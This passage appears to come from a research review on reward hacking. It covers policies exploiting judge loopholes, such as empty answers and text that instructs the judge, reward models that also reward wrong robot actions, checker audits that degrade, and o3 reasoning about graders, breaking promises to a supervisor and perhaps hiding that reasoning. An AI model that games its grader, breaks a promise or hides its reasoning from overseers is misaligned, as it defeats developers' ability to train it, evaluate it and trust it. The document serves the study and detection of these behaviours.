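Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's errors a policy would exploit first. Their judges checked answers to mathematics problems against known answers, and some judges accepted responses that contained no mathematics. The study covers 14 kinds of trick, including empty answers, bare claims to be correct and text written as an instruction to the judge.

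Lyu and colleagues combine how often the policy tries a trick with how often the judge accepts it, in a measure called *exposure*:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

The runs had 256 responses per step. If the policy uses a trick in 4% of its responses and the judge accepts it 25% of the time, the exposure, or average number of responses per step rewarded for using the trick, is 2.56. If the policy uses another trick in only 0.3% of its responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is 0.69. The policy should therefore exploit the first trick sooner, even though the judge usually catches it.

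To make the tricks common enough to study, Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on examples that included them. They then trained it against seven judges in runs of 300 steps. The policy exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The judges' accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

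Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Few honest answers succeed on these problems, so a rewarded trick scores well above the other answers in its group, and its advantage is about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the original trick blocked, the policy exploited a different one only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

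Without the special fine-tuning, the policy tried a trick in only 19 of 174,760 responses and did not learn to exploit any in 300 steps. If a judge accepted every attempt, that would give about 0.03 rewarded responses per step. In the main runs, exploitation began after a trick had been rewarded roughly 230 to 800 times. At that rate, a run as long as R1-Zero's, with 10,400 steps, would produce nearly 300 rewarded responses, which is within that range. Rewards that far apart may not have the same cumulative effect, but 300 steps without exploitation are still weak evidence about a run more than 30 times as long. The method also requires a list of tricks to test, so it cannot detect one that nobody has thought of.

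### Watching the run

During training, a developer can compare the reward with evidence that does not affect it, such as verdicts from stronger judges, human audits or, for rubric rewards, the self-internalisation gap.

These checks have to be frequent. Wang and colleagues planted a known bias in a judge, and in five of the six runs where exploitation occurred, the rewarded feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of its start. An audit every 500 steps could easily miss the feature until it had spread through most of the output.

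They also found an early sign of when exploitation would begin. In the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, they compared the odds of finding the feature in successful responses with the odds in unsuccessful ones. On medical questions, exploitation began at step 68 when the ratio of these odds was 1.02 and at step 460 when it was 0.57. Instruction following showed the same pattern. But this calculation requires knowing which feature to count, which is usually what the developer is trying to discover on an ordinary run.

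Statistics of the policy itself can help show that a reward is failing. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer responses, while response length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Growing length is an easy warning sign to measure, though the training algorithm can also cause it. Huang and colleagues found clear differences between the policy's hidden states for eight overoptimised responses and eight normal ones. This suggests that a detector could use hidden states, but training it would first require identified examples of overoptimised responses. KL divergence from the starting policy is less promising, because a policy that exploits its reward may have moved no further than one that does not.

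### Failures that rise along with success

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies robot policies trained with reward models that score camera images. In the main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. Training against a reward model called Robometer raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that failed because it opened a different drawer also rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of success instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. On a physical robot, Robometer training also raised both success and wrong-drawer failures.

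The usual checks would have missed this problem. A developer who tracked true success would have seen it rise. Robometer also looked accurate before training because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, little better than guessing.

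Both outcomes grow because the best policy under a KL penalty scales each outcome's starting probability in proportion to exp(score ÷ β). With invented scores and β = 0.5:

| Outcome | Share before training | Score | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.70 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.65 | 23% |
| Little progress | 69% | 0.20 | 46% |

Opening the wrong drawer scores below opening the right one but far above attempts that make little progress, so training makes it more common and those attempts rarer. A reward model for advice could fail in the same way if it recognised evasive answers easily but scored confident bad advice almost as highly as good advice. Training would then increase both good advice and confident bad advice.

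This rule can be applied before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack one cube and ignore a decoy. Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would lead the policy to stack the decoy more often. These failures rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two. Once they had identified the error, they could also remove it by scoring images in which the other objects were back in their original positions. To make such a prediction for advice, a developer would have to sort the starting policy's failures into meaningful groups and compare each group's average score with the scores of the responses that group could replace.

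### Audits that get worse as the policy improves

Sorting failures into groups also matters when a developer retests a checker during the run. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) considers tasks in which a response must meet two conditions, such as having the right format and a correct answer. One checker covers only the format. To test it, an auditor measures how often it scores a fully successful response above an unsuccessful one.

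Early in training, most unsuccessful responses have the wrong format, and a good format checker catches them. Later, the policy has learned the format, so nearly all its failures are wrong answers in the right format. The format checker has no basis for marking those down. If q is the share of failures with the right format, then even a perfect format checker gets an audit score of only

(1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

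where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

On school mathematics problems, training doubled the success rate and raised q from 0.16 to 0.96. The formula predicts that a perfect format checker's audit score would fall from 0.92 to 0.52. The real checker's score fell from 0.919 to 0.506, although it still recognised wrong formats almost perfectly. On another task, Cieślak and Łubiński found that the audit scored an imperfect checker higher (0.532) than a perfect one (0.515), because the imperfect checker also picked up a little information about the other condition.

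A developer who trusts such an audit may retrain a checker that was working. If the labels record only overall success, the checker learns to predict that instead of format. Correct format labels do not fully solve the problem, because the policy's latest responses contain almost no format errors to learn from. In every comparison on an electrocardiogram benchmark, retraining on overall success made the checker worse at its own task on responses from outside the current policy. Keeping enough examples of the failures it was meant to catch in the training data prevented this. Developers should therefore test each checker on those failures, including old ones that the policy no longer produces. The same applies to a judge that scores separate criteria in a rubric.

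### Policies that reason about the grader

The tests so far rely on the policy coming across errors by chance and behaving the same whether or not anyone is checking. That assumption is becoming less safe. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the reasoning model o3 reasoned increasingly about how a task might be graded or monitored during part of its capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which it said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, which also appeared in a task where the total length stayed about the same. More recent training runs show a similar increase.

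A model could reason about its grader without acting on that reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether beliefs about the grader changed what o3 did. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

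| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The trend was similar for harmless choices of coding style. Over four checkpoints, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional law, while its choices between those other authorities changed much less. The measure also rose in a model other researchers trained to cheat on programming tests, from 33 to 86 points on one style choice.

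This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a policy more sensitive to what it predicts the grader will reward. But it comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents a good deal before the method worked reliably. The grader in the documents was an automatic code grader, so the effect may differ for reward models that predict human preferences.

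The result makes it risky to rely on measurements from weaker models. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and many later experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A policy that can work out what a judge is likely to accept may try a trick it almost never used before training, so its exposure at the start would be misleadingly low. Measurements from early in a run can mislead in the same way. A developer who tested only the early o3 checkpoint would have found a difference of 16 points and had no reason to expect a difference of 78 points later.

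Held-out evaluators also become less informative if the policy can recognise them. In one alignment test that tempts a model to falsify records, the share of samples in which the model reasoned about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% at the end of this stage to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model now behaved well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about grading and oversight.

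Højmark and colleagues suggest applying their measurement to checkpoints during training, since a sudden rise might be a sign that the grader has begun to reward something its developers did not intend. They have not yet tested whether the rise would come in time to stop the run.
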